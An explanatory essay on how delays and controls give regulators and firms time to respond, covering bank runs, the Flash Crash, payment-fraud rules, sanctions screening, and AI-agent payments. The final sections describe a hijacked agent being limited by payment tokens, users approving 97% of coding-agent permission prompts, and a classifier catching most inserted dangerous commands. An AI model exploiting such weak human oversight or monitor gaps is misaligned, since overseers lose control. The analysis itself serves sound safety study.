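Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank in the United States, had $188 billion in deposits when it failed in September 2008. Its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), reported that customers withdrew $16.7 billion starting on 15 September. This took eight business days, according to *Deposit run at WaMu forced their hand, regulators say* (Reckard, 2008), so withdrawals averaged about $2.1 billion a day, or 1.1% of deposits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to a limit, auctioned the bank, and JPMorgan Chase took it over on the evening of 25 September. According to the FDIC, neither uninsured depositors nor the insurance fund lost money.

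Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed much faster. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) gives the times. At 4:06 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that its deposits had fallen more than forecast, that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion, and that it needed new capital. On Thursday customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected requests for more than $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it at 11:39 a.m. on Friday, just before it opened in California. PBS noted that they usually wait until the end of the business day to close a bank.

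The regulators had about 43 and a half hours between the announcement and the closure. They used the time to shut the bank, but they didn't have a buyer ready, and the FDIC at first said that uninsured customers would not get all their money immediately. It did not promise to protect every depositor until Sunday. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set up an emergency lending programme for other banks the same evening. Much of this work took place over a weekend, when banks did not send wire transfers to one another. This pause was an incidental friction, and it gave the regulators more time than they had between the announcement and the closure.

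They could also move T. First Republic, a bank with many of the same customers, lost $25 billion in deposits that Friday and another $40 billion on Monday. Eleven large banks then deposited $30 billion with it, and it borrowed as much as $109 billion from the Federal Reserve. It lasted until 1 May, when the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase.

The orderly sale of Washington Mutual owed a good deal to early detection as well as to slow withdrawals. HousingWire reported that FDIC officials told a later inquiry they had time to arrange the deal because they had known of the bank's troubles in advance, and JPMorgan was already examining the bank's assets. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities", according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review. There had been public signs. Kelly and Rose point out that Silicon Valley Bank's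 shares had fallen further in the preceding year than those of almost any other bank in two leading indexes. If somebody had lined up a buyer in February, the time needed to respond, r, would have been much shorter in March.

### How much did online banking matter?

Smartphones may not explain the difference between 1.1% a day and 25% a day. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) tests whether they do by comparing severe runs since 1984. It dates the run on Washington Mutual from 8 September, a week earlier than the regulator did.

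| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits insured | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% in 7 business days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% in 12 business days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% in 1 day, 62% more expected the next |
| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 10% | 20% in 1 day, 9% more expected the next |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% in about 5 to 10 business days |

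The run on Continental Illinois is evidence against blaming smartphones for fast bank runs. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and Continental gave its customers software to send transfers anywhere in the world from their own terminals. During the run, the bank's lobby was calm while staff in the wire room watched one withdrawal order after another go out. The St. Louis Fed essay concludes that later technology sped up withdrawals by several hours or by a day or two, mainly for households and small businesses. Large depositors could move money easily about forty years before a run emptied a bank in two days. As Surden argued about court records, the effort an action takes and people's behaviour can change at very different times.

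Kelly and Rose go further, arguing that apps and social media do not explain the speed of the 2023 runs well. (Rose also wrote the St. Louis Fed essay, so the two works are not independent.) Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million, whereas banking apps typically limit customers to four- or five-figure sums a day. Kelly and Rose also examine runs on five cryptocurrency platforms in 2022. Customers had apps and no deposit insurance, and there was plenty of discussion on Twitter, yet the runs lasted ten days on average and took about 21% of the funds.

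Studies of many banks find that online banking has a modest effect on deposit outflows. A bank with 5.8 fewer branches per billion dollars of deposits lost 4.4% more of its uninsured deposits around the time of the crisis, according to the NBER's *Banks That Relied on Branches, Not Remote Depositors, Fared Better*. Fascione, Scheubel and colleagues studied large banks in the euro area and found that online banking slightly amplified extreme outflows, while a mobile app had no additional effect. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, found that when interest rates rise, deposits leave faster from banks that offer an app and brokerage services. That finding is about customers seeking better returns over months rather than customers in a panic.

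The best evidence on who ran comes from a May 2026 study in which FDIC staff analysed transaction records. According to Banking Dive, 74% of Silicon Valley Bank's top depositors, those with at least $49 million, ran. American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* reports that this group, the largest 0.5% of depositors, held 39% of the bank's deposits, and that most of the money that left the three failed banks went by wire. Customers whose deposits were fully insured mostly stayed, and their balances grew at Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic.

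None of these studies measures exactly how much each cause contributed to the difference between 2008 and 2023, but they agree that large, uninsured depositors mattered far more than apps. They disagree about why those depositors moved so fast. The St. Louis Fed essay stresses that the depositors knew one another. Start-ups shared investors, who advised them to withdraw, and the news travelled by phone and private message. Kelly and Rose accept that these ties helped start the runs, but they attribute the speed to doubts about whether the banks' whole line of business could survive. If the St. Louis Fed essay is right, the friction that disappeared was the time it takes scattered customers to hear bad news and act on it. No bank was maintaining that friction, and a bank that recruited all its customers from one industry gave it up, probably without noticing.

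A day or two still matters more for response time than for explaining the runs, and small frictions help most when there is already little time to respond. If Thursday's and Friday's withdrawals had come two business days later, the regulators would have had the weekend before the run instead of after it. That would have more than doubled their time, even though the run would still have been the fastest on record.

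Deposit insurance is a deliberate control that remained effective as technology made withdrawals faster. It removes the reason to run, so it doesn't matter much to an insured customer whether a withdrawal takes three days or three seconds. Its weakness in 2023 was coverage, since it protected only 6% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank.

### The Flash Crash

Automation removed hours of delay from a large stock market sale, and a deliberate control later restored part of that delay. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. In the company's earlier sale of that size, traders had done part of the work by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours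 to sell. This time the sale took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. By 2:45 the contract had lost about 5% in less than five minutes. Software at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for some minutes, a few to one cent, but by about three o'clock most were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

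No regulator could have worked out what was happening and intervened in that half hour. The five-second halt succeeded because it had been installed beforehand and because the firms on the other side were also trading by computer, so five seconds was long enough for them to reconsider. The cancellations also helped, because a trade that an exchange can undo the next day has not yet done irreversible harm. T therefore came much later than the crash.

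The US exchanges already had market-wide halts, introduced after the 1987 crash. But these required a fall of at least 10%, and the market never quite fell that far. The regulators and exchanges then added three more controls.

| Control | In force from | Trigger | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in a single share | June 2010 | Price moves 10% within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Price bands for single shares, which replaced the first pause | April 2013 | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
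| Revised market-wide halt | April 2013 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes |
| The same, final stage | April 2013 | S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Rest of the day |

The first replacement therefore took five weeks, and the full set took almost three years. The replacements work differently from the old friction. A trader working by hand slows every large sale, harmless or not, before anyone has noticed a problem, whereas a circuit breaker imposes a delay only after prices have moved sharply and alerted people. A five-minute delay at that point may be more useful to them than five hours spread over the selling.

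The new halts also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, after prices fell sharply at the opening, they stopped trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. When some of the underlying shares were also halted, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, so they were less willing to buy.

An essay on AI as a "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the Flash Crash as a good example of regulation catching up with a new danger. That seems fair, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The crash was public, the exchanges had a record of every trade, one regulator had authority over all the stock exchanges, and the damage was mostly reversible. Five weeks is quick for a new rule, but it is still too late if the first failure is irreversible.

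### When writing takes no effort

Many institutions that accept written submissions have relied on the effort of writing to keep the number manageable, although no one chose it as a limit. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* invites stories from anyone, and for years the labour of writing one kept submissions to a number its editors could read. In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, it received about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside about 700 by people. The editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February and reopened them the following month.

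Clarke detected the problem easily because he could see the pile of submissions growing and recognised the style. He could also close submissions in a minute, but this hurt honest writers, who could not submit anything in the meantime.

A public consultation is harder to protect, because an agency can't stop listening to the public. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules about equal treatment of internet traffic. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted about 7.7 million using software that made up names and addresses, and the broadband industry had paid for campaigns that produced millions more in the names of real people. Journalists and researchers raised suspicions at the time, but the commission voted in December 2017 and the attorney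 general's findings came in 2021, more than three years after T. The fake comments predated modern language models and were often copies or simple variations. Language models can make each comment different, which removes one of the easier ways to spot a fake.

Such a flood slows responses even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an agency receives 50 complaints a day and its staff can read 50, so a report of a dangerous product is read the same day. If software raises the number of complaints to 500 a day and the staff stays the same, the backlog grows by 450 a day. After ten days it is 4,500, and a new report at the end of the queue waits 90 days. The extra complaints have delayed the detection of a danger unrelated to them. The agency can buy software to sort the complaints, but it then depends on that software to flag the one that matters.

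### Work that still needs hands

Writing was an easy friction to remove because the whole task happens on a computer. Laboratory work requires physical skill, and the evidence so far is more reassuring there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, some of whom could ask large language models for help while the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the full series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, even though language models had by then outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

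The researchers registered their analysis in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which makes this trial much better evidence than the small pilots before it. But the percentages amount to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a considerable effect in either direction. It does show that most beginners failed with or without help. The friction was a matter of manual skill and judgement, and on-screen advice did not remove it. The participants used mid-2025 models, and later ones are more capable, so the result needs repeating.

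The trial also tested only one route, in which a beginner does the lab work personally. Another route is a cloud lab, where customers operate automated equipment remotely through software. Clumsiness with a pipette matters much less there, but the customer still has to design a workable experiment and pass any checks the lab makes on its customers. We can't tell from the trial how long that route would take. Where machines replace technicians, the lab also loses people who might have noticed that an experiment looked odd.

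Forecasts differ on how long physical work will need people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour, from mining to chip-making. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

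Lee's case rests largely on technologies that worked but spread slowly. He visited a company whose robots were already delivering lunches on a university campus, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they were not, although he could think of no technical breakthrough they had needed. Robots break down, repairs cost money, and for most jobs a simple machine with a person beside it is cheaper than a humanoid robot. He also stresses tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but never write down. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

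Cotra replies that firms will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, a better model could improve many existing robots at once, and the friction would disappear sooner than the slow growth of robot factories suggests.

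Their disagreement matters less for a response window than it may seem, because a harmful project needs much less than a self-sustaining economy of machines. Lee himself accepts that an AI system could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. A project that can hire a few people does not have to wait for robots, though those people may ask what the work is for or refuse to do it.

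### The average firm and the fastest one

Incidental frictions in ordinary businesses probably last a long time, judging by the history of electric power. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the economist Paul David's work showing that electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. They could learn how to do this only by experiment.

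The essay predicts that AI will spread slowly for similar reasons. It cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recently, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, a small increase given how quickly the models improved over that period.

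Part of the slowness the essay describes is deliberate. It notes that software for predicting crime or insurance risk still relies mostly on decades-old statistical methods. It gives safety as a major reason and says that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution. It predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, but that part of the forecast depends on people keeping the rules.

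Even if the forecast is right about the average firm, we can infer little from it about the quickest route through the economy. Suppose an ordinary supplier fills an order in ten days and an automated one in two, and suppose, generously, that every firm using AI is fully automated. As the automated share rises from 18% to 22%, the average delay falls by less than eight hours, from 8.56 days to 8.24. A buyer who looks for the fastest supplier waits two days both before and after the change.

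The average level of automation matters more when a product has few suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 22% chance of being automated, a buyer with ten suppliers will find at least one fast one 92% of the time, a buyer with five 71% of the time, and a buyer with one 22% of the time. The average also matters for accidents. If an AI system's mistake passes through four firms chosen at random, all four will be automated in only about one case in 430, so somebody at one of them would usually have days to notice it. Slow adoption therefore gives real protection against accidents that spread through ordinary commerce, but much less against anyone who seeks out the fastest suppliers.

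Friction can also slow the people who have to respond. Hospitals, regulators and public health agencies work in the areas where the Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts AI will arrive last. An attacker can choose the quickest laboratory or wholesaler in the country, while a town depends on its local hospital. If responders adopt AI more slowly than the fastest suppliers do, T moves earlier and r stays the same.

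## Does commercial pressure weaken deliberate controls too?

Deliberate controls cost money, and a firm can drop one it finds too expensive as readily as it drops a slow form. Whether it does depends largely on who loses money once the control is gone.

### When a firm keeps a control

Let c be the cost of a control per transaction, L the average loss it prevents per transaction, and s the share of that loss the firm itself bears. A firm that cares only about money keeps the control if

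s × L > c.

Suppose a check costs 5 cents per transaction and prevents an average loss of 20 cents. It is worth having because it saves a net 15 cents. But a firm that bears 10% of the losses would spend 5 cents to save itself 2, so it drops the check. A firm that bears 50% would save itself 10 cents, so it keeps it. The check saves the firm money only if the firm bears more than 25% of the losses.

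The cost of a control includes lost customers. If a check makes one customer in a hundred give up on a purchase, and a purchase brings $5 of profit, the lost sales alone cost 5 cents per transaction. Competition makes this worse, since those customers can go to a rival that doesn't check. Automation can lower the cost. If software cuts the whole cost to 1 cent, even the firm that bears 10% of the losses keeps the check. So automation, which reliably removes incidental friction, can make firms more likely to keep a deliberate control.

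The model breaks down for rare disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a control costing $100,000 a year would remove that risk. The control would prevent an expected loss of $1 million a year, ten times its cost. But the firm would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, or 0.5% of the harm, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year. Because this is less than the control costs, the firm drops the control, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm.

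Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the firm couldn't pay those either. The law can instead require the control and penalize firms that lack it before anything goes wrong, or it can require the firm to insure against the full loss, which gives the insurer a reason to insist on the control. Payments are a good place to test the model, because the losses are frequent and countable and regulators have recently changed who bears them, but evidence from payments is much less informative about disasters that have never happened.

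### Higher limits on payments

Until 19 March 2026, British law limited how much a customer could spend by tapping a card without a PIN. Each payment could be at most £100, and customers had to prove who they were after spending £300 in total or tapping five times in a row, according to Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*. These caps limited how much a thief could spend by tapping a stolen card. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has removed them. Banks with strong fraud controls can now set their own limits. They can also skip the PIN when they judge a payment to be low-risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA removes contactless limit requirement* (2025).

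Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that the banks held off on any immediate change, even though their new freedom looks like a control giving way to convenience. Based on the model, one reason may be that a bank that raises its limit pays for much of the resulting theft, because banks must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, as Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025) points out. The FCA also kept a way to step in. Under its guidance, described in Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026), a significant rise in fraud could mean that a bank's payments no longer qualify for the exemption. Still, the banks' restraint in the first weeks is weak evidence, since they may have just been slow to change their systems.

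Limits on American instant payments rose much further. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's system for sending money between banks within seconds, had a limit of $500,000 per transfer until the summer of 2025. The Federal Reserve raised it to $1 million and then, in November, to $10 million. The Clearing House, which runs the competing private system, had already raised its limit from $1 million to $10 million in February, according to American Banker's *FedNow to raise transaction limit to $10 million*. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) attributes FedNow's increase to growing commercial demand.

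A limit on each transfer gives people less time than its size suggests. Under the old limit, a thief with access to a company's account needed twenty transfers to take $10 million, but all twenty could go out in the same minute. A per-transfer limit causes a delay only when something also restricts the number of transfers. When FedNow first raised its limit, it also introduced a tool that lets banks set thresholds for the value and frequency of payments by different groups of customers (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *FedNow® Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*). Banks can also keep a lower limit of their own (PYMNTS, *FedNow Increases Transaction Limit to $10 Million*).

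So in both countries the decision moved from a central rule to individual banks. A bank knows its customers better than a regulator does and can give a car dealer a higher limit than a pensioner. But protection varies from bank to bank, and a thief who can choose among accounts will look for the one with the highest limit.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Britain also ran something close to a direct test of the incentive model. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their builder or bank. Because the customer authorised the payment, the bank can leave them with the loss unless a special rule requires a refund. Some banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally.

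The change was larger for the receiving firm, whose share in the model rose from almost nothing to about half. Receiving firms previously had little financial reason to look for criminals among their customers who were collecting stolen money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams in the policies' first year was about 21% (£73 million) lower than in 2023. The number of scam transactions fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

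The firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some of those made no cut at all. Chance could explain part of this, because firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year, but chance alone is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five.

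Interviews support this explanation. The chief executive of one firm outside the voluntary code led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, which the firm called "the main driver behind the investment". The firm built models to spot suspicious payments, monitored incoming money more closely and began to hold risky payments before releasing them. Another firm, which already refunded most victims and whose share had changed less, said the rule sped up its plans but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path".

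From October 2023 the regulator had also published figures on how well the largest banking groups handled fraud, but this evidently did less to encourage prevention than making firms pay for losses. Frontier Economics found that firms used the figures to compare themselves with one another but added little new prevention as a result. Customers did not appear to leave the banks with poor results either.

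The evaluation doesn't establish how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The evaluation's main estimate also counts only scams reported within six months, because later reports were still missing when the researchers collected the data. That leaves out many investment scams, which may take victims 18 months on average to report. But the fall could also understate the rule's effect, because fraud might well have grown without it as online payments increased and criminals got better tools.

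Some of the fraud also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing, and the figures for the overall fall include most of them.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends partly on the payments abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the whole £39 million rise in foreign scams were displaced British fraud, the fall in losses would shrink to £34 million, less than the firms spent. That assumption is pessimistic, the two sets of figures use different dates, and the comparison leaves out the distress that victims avoided. Still, it shows that the rule's net benefit depends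 heavily on how much fraud moves to payments the rule doesn't cover, where firms still bear a small share of the loss.

There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers careless, as critics had expected. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, though some firms said it was hard to reject claims on that ground. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so most could not have become less careful because of it. That could change as more people learn about it. The Payment Systems Regulator's (2026) dashboard, updated in July, still showed no indication after 18 months that people were significantly less cautious.

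Refund rates also vary between firms. Firms refunded 54% of all scam losses before the rule and 65% after it, but individual firms' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record cases differently and partly because they apply the exceptions differently. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The consultation will include proposals to make firms apply the rule more consistently (Payment Systems Regulator, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*).

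### Holds and cooling-off periods

A firm usually has to stop a scam payment before it leaves. Frontier Economics found that sending firms got back only 16% of the money in refundable claims, because criminals quickly move it on. In the terms used earlier, T comes soon after the payment, so a firm that wants more time has to hold the money back.

Speed rules used to limit how long a British bank could hold a suspicious payment. The law normally requires the money to arrive by the end of the next business day, and an instant payment usually arrives within seconds. New regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, let a bank take up to 72 hours longer when it suspects fraud, according to an official memorandum published by Better Regulation. The FCA's *FG24/6*, its guidance on the new power, describes the maximum as four business days. Financial Institutions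 News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that the bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the first day, and may hold the payment only as long as it needs to decide whether to send it.

This delay is well placed because the bank can use it only after something has raised its suspicion. It also gives staff time to call the customer. In an APP scam the customer often insists on paying, and specialist teams told Frontier Economics that they had to talk people out of the criminal's story, which they called "breaking the spell". The delay doesn't help when software fails to flag a payment in the few seconds before it leaves.

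Singapore puts a delay at another point, after somebody activates a new digital security token, the feature in a banking app that approves payments. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, requires a 12-hour cooling-off period during which the token can't be used for high-risk actions, such as adding a payee or raising a transfer limit. A criminal who has stolen a customer's password typically needs to set up a token on another phone. The bank must also alert the customer to the activation, so a customer who was asleep at the time can still respond before the 12 hours end.

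Since 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have also held or refused transfers for 24 hours when somebody rapidly drains more than half of an account that contained at least S$50,000. If a bank fails in this or another duty under the framework, and a customer loses money to a phishing scam the framework covers, the bank pays. That gives it a reason to keep the delay even when customers complain.

In an April 2026 discussion paper, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed a blunter measure, a one-hour delay on many digital payments above 10,000 rupees (a little over $100).

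| Place | What starts the delay | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | Somebody activates a new security token | 12 hours | In force since December 2024 |
| Singapore | Rapid transfers drain most of a large account | 24 hours | At main retail banks since 2025 |
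| India | A payment above 10,000 rupees | 1 hour | Proposed in April 2026 |

India's one-hour delay would apply whether or not anyone suspected fraud, so it would help only victims who realise their mistake within the hour. Someone frightened into paying by a caller may well realise once the call ends. A victim of an investment scam, who may not realise for a year or more, would gain nothing. Because honest customers would also have to wait, this is the kind of control that loses support fastest if its benefits are hard to see.

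### How sanctions screening works

Sanctions screening starts with software that compares the names in a bank's records or payments with the government lists. An exact comparison would miss too much, because a name written in Arabic or Russian can have several English spellings, and people leave out middle names. The software therefore scores how similar two names are and reports a hit when the score passes a threshold. An analyst then compares dates of birth, addresses and nationalities to decide whether the customer is the person on the list. The analyst may also have to find out who owns a company, because sanctions on an owner can extend to the business.

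The analyst's review takes longer than the comparison. HFW's *SEPA and instant payments sanctions compliance* likewise says that false hits and questions of ownership are likely to need time and human judgement.

Most hits are false because listed people are rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which ten involve somebody on a list. If the software catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it produces about 5,010 hits, of which 99.8% are false. At five minutes each, checking them would occupy about 52 analysts for a full working day. The real share of false hits varies, and banks seldom publish it, but industry estimates commonly exceed 90%. A higher threshold for flagging payments would reduce the work but miss more of the listed people. False hits are occasionally useful, as one was in the Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016, but too rarely for a bank to pay 52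 analysts for that reason alone.

Banks pay for sanctions checks because of liability. A payment to a sanctioned company usually costs the bank nothing in itself and may earn it a fee. The harm falls on a government's foreign policy, so without a law the bank would bear almost none of the loss. Governments make banks bear some of it by imposing fines. In the United States, the Treasury can fine a bank for a prohibited payment even if the bank didn't know it was prohibited. This liability is why banks have kept the checks through decades of faster payments, despite an error rate that would end most commercial projects.

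### The EU's ten-second rule

The control has survived, but it has changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks to offer euro transfers that reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any time. Banks in the euro area have had to receive such transfers since 9 January 2025 and offer to send them since 9 October 2025. Banks in other EU countries must receive them by 9 January 2027 and offer to send them by 9 July 2027.

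When banks screened both parties to every instant payment, they had to reject whatever the software flagged, because an analyst could not review it within ten seconds. According to the regulation's preamble, the large majority of flagged payments involved nobody on the EU's asset-freeze lists. The EU now requires each bank to check all its customers against those lists at least once a day, and again immediately whenever a list changes. Banks may no longer repeat that check during an instant payment.

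An account that belongs to a listed person should already be frozen before anyone tries to use it, and the analysts can take more than ten seconds over a doubtful match. This keeps the control but removes the delay. The ban on per-payment checks does not affect checks under other countries' sanctions, other kinds of EU sanctions or money-laundering laws, so a European bank may still screen an instant payment against the American list.

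But the new arrangement removes a second check. Before, the sender's bank and the recipient's bank could each screen both names. Now only a listed person's own bank checks for them. If each bank independently caught 90% of listed people, together they caught 99%. The second check added less if both banks used the same software, and a bank that knows its customer's date of birth may catch more listed people than either bank did alone before.

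Under the regulation, the maximum fine for neglecting the remaining check must be at least 10% of annual turnover for a bank and at least €5 million for an individual. Fining senior managers partly addresses the problem of bankruptcy, because a manager can lose money even if the firm is willing to take the risk. The same legislators thus removed one check because it was slow and made another more expensive to neglect. Commercial pressure did play a part, since the regulation exists to make instant payments more widely used. A review due in 2028 will examine how well the new system avoids obstructing payments, but the regulation does not require it to examine whether more sanctioned people get through.

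Two further provisions show that a control's effect depends on its details. Banks must check, free of charge, whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't, but the customer can pay anyway. Customers can also set a cap on their instant payments and change it at any time before a payment. The cap protects against a thief who cannot change it, but a criminal who can persuade a customer to send €20,000 can probably also persuade them to raise the cap first. Singapore's 12-hour rule addresses a similar weakness when a new token is involved, because it also delays raising the limit.

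### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. People can send it directly, with no bank in between to screen the payment, but the issuer can write software that freezes the tokens at a particular address. The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions and to comply with lawful orders to do so. The act takes effect by January 2027.

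A freeze works differently from a bank's check. For a transfer between two private wallets, it usually comes after somebody has noticed the crime and told the issuer, so its success depends on d and r. A thief who exchanges the stolen stablecoins for Bitcoin within ten minutes escapes the freeze, because Bitcoin has no issuer and nobody can freeze it. Many thieves have little reason to wait, but if one does wait a day, the issuer can regain control of all the tokens at once, however many times they have moved.

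### Payments by AI agents

Some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for somebody, can now make purchases by starting payments on behalf of a person or firm. A mistaken or hijacked agent can therefore spend real money. The companies that build these payment schemes have put limits into the permission to pay before any large loss forced them to.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It is designed so that the agent passes on a payment token instead of receiving the customer's card number. The token works only for a named merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same month, relies on digitally signed records, called mandates, of what the customer authorised. A customer who is present signs for a particular basket of goods. One who wants the agent to act later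 can sign for a purchase under stated conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 as soon as sales open.

The customer, or the platform acting on the customer's approval, sets these limits for each purchase. The bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment, and the merchant can refuse the order. Suppose an agent holds a token that expires in an hour and is valid for up to $80 at one shoe shop. If a malicious web page hijacks the agent, the attacker can't exceed those limits, even if the bank doesn't notice the fraud.

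As with capped bank accounts, though, the number of tokens also matters. A firm that runs a thousand such agents may lose $80,000 before anyone adds up the purchases. If a person approves every token, the protection depends on that person paying attention.

Existing card-payment rules mostly determine who bears the losses, though nobody wrote them with agents in mind. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. If a criminal steals the token, the bank or the merchant will usually bear the loss, and the card network's rules determine which. It's less clear what happens when the customer authorised the agent and the agent bought the wrong thing. The payment may count as authorised, much as a payment in an APP scam does, leaving the customer to seek a refund from the shop. A signed mandate helps by showing whether the agent exceeded its instructions,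 but it doesn't establish whether the company that built the agent must pay if it did. If that company bears little of the loss, then under the model it will loosen the limits as soon as customers find them annoying.

### When people approve everything

The best evidence on how carefully people supervise agents comes from programming. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before changing any file or running any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Each prompt was a deliberate control that stopped the agent until the user answered.

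Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they read plans and mostly clicked through commands. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests were harmless. Many users had also weakened the control themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

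Anthropic then tested the prompts directly. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

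The results suggest that combining the classifier with the testers would add little. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

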